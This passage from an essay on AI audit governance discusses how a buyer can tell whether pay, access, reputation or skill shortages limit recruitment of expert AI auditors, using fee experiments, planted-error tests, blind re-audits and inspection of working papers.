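A buyer with a short list can raise the fee in stages and compare who accepts each time. It might offer €450 a day for the first assignment and €900 for a similar one six months later. Other things may change in those six months, such as developers' salaries or the panel's reputation, so the buyer could raise the fee for biologists first and for security specialists later. If acceptances then rose only among the biologists, the fee would be a more likely cause than a change that affected everyone. The buyer should keep the fee fixed throughout each assignment,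 or experts will learn to wait for a better offer.

Surveys of people who declined are cheaper, but respondents don't have to act on their answers, so it is better to make some of them a real second offer. If ten people say they would accept €900 and only three do when the buyer offers it, money was probably not the main obstacle for the other seven.

Several regulators could also use the same invitation form and pool their records. Five bodies that each invited 40 people a year would have 400 records after two years. But many would concern the same people, so they would be less informative than records of 400 different experts.

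Penetration testing, accounting and statistics are large enough professions for a randomized trial. A buyer could offer several hundred practitioners a short review at one of two fees, assigned at random, and then test those who accept. The results would apply best to AI auditors who come from those professions, and would be a poor guide to people who would otherwise work for an AI developer.

### Testing the people and their work

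Ratings made before the invitation are based on past work, which may have been easier or may owe a lot to a co-author. A better comparison would give the same practical test to people who accept and people who decline. Those who decline will want to be paid, but a one-day test for 20 of them at €2,000 each would cost only €40,000. If those who declined do much better than those who accepted, the terms are leaving the buyer with weaker auditors. The people who agree to take the test may not be typical of everyone who declined, so the buyer should also report how many refused the test.

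Journals have used planted errors in this way. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not.

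The reviewers were people the journal already used, so a low score does not by itself mean that a fee has attracted the wrong people. To check that, the buyer needs to compare the scores of experts who accepted with the scores of those who declined. Planted errors are better for comparing groups than for ranking individuals, because one person's score on a single test varies a lot by chance. An expert who finds 30% of major errors on average would find anywhere from one to four of nine planted errors about 86% of the time.

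For an AI audit, a tester could alter a safety report so that its conclusion no longer follows from its results, or remove a day of monitoring records, and then see who notices. The buyer should tell auditors beforehand that some material will contain planted faults, and must remove these faults from the evidence before anyone writes a real report.

The buyer can test auditors on real work by choosing some assignments at random and having a second team repeat them without seeing the first team's conclusions, as with the back-checks on pollution readings in Gujarat. Suppose the first team reports eight serious faults and the second reports six, with four in common. The first team found four of the second team's six, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of the faults. This estimate is probably too high, because both teams may miss the same subtle faults.

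Inspectors can also read an auditor's working papers, the records of what she tested and what she found. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for audits of listed companies in the United States. In its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These failings do not mean the accounts were wrong. The board also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate how common such failings are across all audits.

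Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body could inspect AI audits only if auditors kept records of their prompts, failed attempts and access requests, and if their contracts with developers let it read those records.

Working papers can show whether a poor audit came from lack of ability or lack of effort. Suppose an auditor finds most of the planted faults in a supervised test, but her working papers show only two days of testing in a ten-day audit. She is capable of better work, so the buyer should check her hours, or pay for more of them if the fee covered only two days. A more expensive replacement might do just as little testing.

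### When pay is the problem

| What the buyer observes | Most likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The best people decline, say the fee is too low and accept when it rises | Pay | A higher fee |
| Good people join the panel but refuse long assignments | Pay or time | Payment for every working day, or shorter tasks |
| People decline at any reasonable fee and mention missing records or publication bans | Access | Better terms with the developer |
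| People would do the work anonymously but not under their own names | Reputation | Editorial independence and support against public attacks |
| Able people want to join but own shares or have the wrong nationality | Eligibility rules | Narrower exclusions or limited roles |
| The list is short, and those who decline do as badly on tests as those who accept | Shortage of skill | Training and recruitment from other fields |

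Recruitment can be difficult for several reasons at once. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office, which the scientific panel advises, has had trouble recruiting its own staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that very few AI specialists had European nationality, and that those in demand often moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred to live in Europe's AI hubs. A wish to hire from a range of countries may have narrowed the choice further.

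A buyer who cannot tell whether pay or access is the main obstacle can test both on the candidates it most wants. In the example above, 16 of the top 20 candidates did not accept. The buyer could offer eight of them, chosen at random, twice the fee on the same terms, and offer the other eight the right to publish at the original fee. If one person accepted the higher fee and seven accepted the right to publish, the difference would be too large to dismiss as chance, even with only 16 people.
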